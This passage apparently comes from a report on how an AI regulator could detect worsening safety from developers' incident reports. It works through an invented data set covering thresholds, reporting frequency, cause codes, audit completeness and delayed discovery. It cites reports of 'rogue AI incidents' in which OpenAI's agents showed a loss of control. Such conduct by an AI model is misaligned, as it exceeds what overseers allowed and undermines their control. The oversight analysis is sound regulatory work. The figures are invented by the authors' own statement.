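The NRC threshold of 12 problem resolution findings in 12 months gives a different result. Applied to the invented counts, it would produce a theme after quarter 4 (28 events in the past year) and again after quarter 6 (56), then a cross-cutting issue after quarter 8 (102). But a developer with a steady 10 per cent share would also have passed the threshold, with about 21 such events in the first year. The NRC set the threshold for nuclear plants, which have far fewer inspection findings than these developers have events, so an AI regulator could not simply copy the number.

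### Yearly reports

If the developer reported once a year, the regulator would receive the first report in month 13. It would expect 21 events from known problems and see 28. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 8 per cent of the time, so the rule would not trigger. The second report, with 102 events against about 40 expected, would trigger the rule, but it would not arrive until month 25.

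Yearly reporting therefore delays the letter by nine months. In quarters 7 and 8 alone, the developer reports 65 more events with this cause and has two of its four serious incidents. The figures do not show that an earlier letter would have prevented them.

*Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019), a review of statistical monitoring methods, points out that counting events over a fixed interval always delays detection, because the counts have to accumulate first. The alternative is to track the time between events. That could suit severe incidents, which developers report individually, but using it for minor events would require developers to report each one immediately.

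### No cause codes

Without cause codes, the regulator would have to rely on the corrected rate. Suppose it treats 50 events per million hours as normal and somehow knows the completeness exactly. In quarter 8 it would expect 100 reports and receive 120. Chance would produce at least that many about 3 per cent of the time, so even this quarter would not meet the 2 per cent limit, and no earlier quarter comes as close.

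The second year's total would raise a clear alarm, with 397 reports against 343 expected. But the alarm would come about nine months later than with codes, and only if the audits were far more precise than they are likely to be. The regulator would also have little to ask the developer beyond why things had got worse.

Broad codes fall in between. Suppose 40 per cent of reports normally belong to a wide category that includes known problems, and the other reports in that category change at the same rate as reports outside it. The same rule would trigger in quarter 7, two quarters later than with the specific code. The NRC accepted a similar loss of detail when it reduced its 23 codes to three. Gavrilas also considered ending the programme, but recommended keeping it because problems in these areas had often been the root cause of significant performance issues at plants.

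### An audit that overstates completeness

Suppose the auditors search only where the developer has already looked and report 80 per cent completeness in every quarter. The corrected rate would fall from 50 to 37.5 per million hours, and the regulator would draw the same wrong conclusion as it would without an audit.

A much smaller error would hide the rise. If the audit put completeness at 60 per cent for quarter 8 instead of 50, the corrected rate would be 50, the same as at the start. An audit that overstated completeness by the same proportion every quarter would make every estimate too low, but the estimates would still rise by a fifth. A regulator should therefore keep the audit method stable, even if it suspects that the method misses some events.

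The change in causes depends on which events are missing, though not on the estimated completeness. In quarter 8 the developer reports 36 events from known problems and leaves out about 120 events of all kinds. The true share of events from known problems could therefore be anywhere from about 15 per cent, if none of the missing events had this cause, to about 65 per cent, if all of them did. Auditors can narrow this range by coding the causes of events they find themselves.

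Dividing one published total by another is also an unreliable way to estimate completeness. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October. California's Attorney General later sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Dividing 19 by 80 would give a completeness of 24 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless because the 80 is an allegation and the two lists may not count the same kind of event.

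### Late discoveries

The example assumes that auditors examine each quarter the same length of time after it ends. If they examined all eight quarters together at the end, even a healthy developer could appear to report less and less, because its staff would have had two years to find the events of quarter 1 and only a few weeks to find those of quarter 8.

OpenAI's disclosures show how large this effect can be. Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* cites an estimate of about two dozen incidents by mid-September 2026, and the number kept rising as staff went through old logs.

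*Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) describes a table with a row for each period in which events happened and a column for each length of reporting delay. A regulator that kept such a table could compare quarter 8 with quarter 1 as each stood after three months.

The regulator also needs to match each count to the right audit. Suppose the developer later finds another 24 events from quarter 8, which raises its total to 144 and completeness to 60 per cent. The estimate is still 240 events. If the regulator divided the new total by the old 50 per cent, it would get 288 events, or 72 per million hours, and wrongly infer a deterioration.

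### What depends on the invented figures

The figures in this example were chosen to contain a decline, so they do not show how often AI developers behave this way, or that reporting tends to become less complete as more known problems go unfixed. The size of the changes, the p-value and the alarm in quarter 5 are specific to this data set.

The figures are also unrealistically smooth, since real counts would vary by chance around the same averages. With that variation, the rule would trigger by quarter 5 about 80% of the time, and before quarter 5 about 40% of the time. A healthy developer would also trigger it in roughly one in ten two-year periods for this cause alone.

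Other results do not depend on the example's figures. The reported rate will fall whenever completeness falls by a larger proportion than the true rate rises. The regulator cannot tell from total reports whether a company is growing or deteriorating unless it also knows the exposure. An audit error that stays proportionally the same does not affect the trend, but a growing error can create a false trend or hide a real one.

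A regulator that only divides reports by agent-hours can also mistake improvement for decline. If the quarters ran in reverse, from 8 to 1, the developer's estimated event rate would fall from 60 to 50 per million hours and completeness would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Its reported rate would still rise from 30 to 40, so the regulator would investigate a developer that was getting safer.
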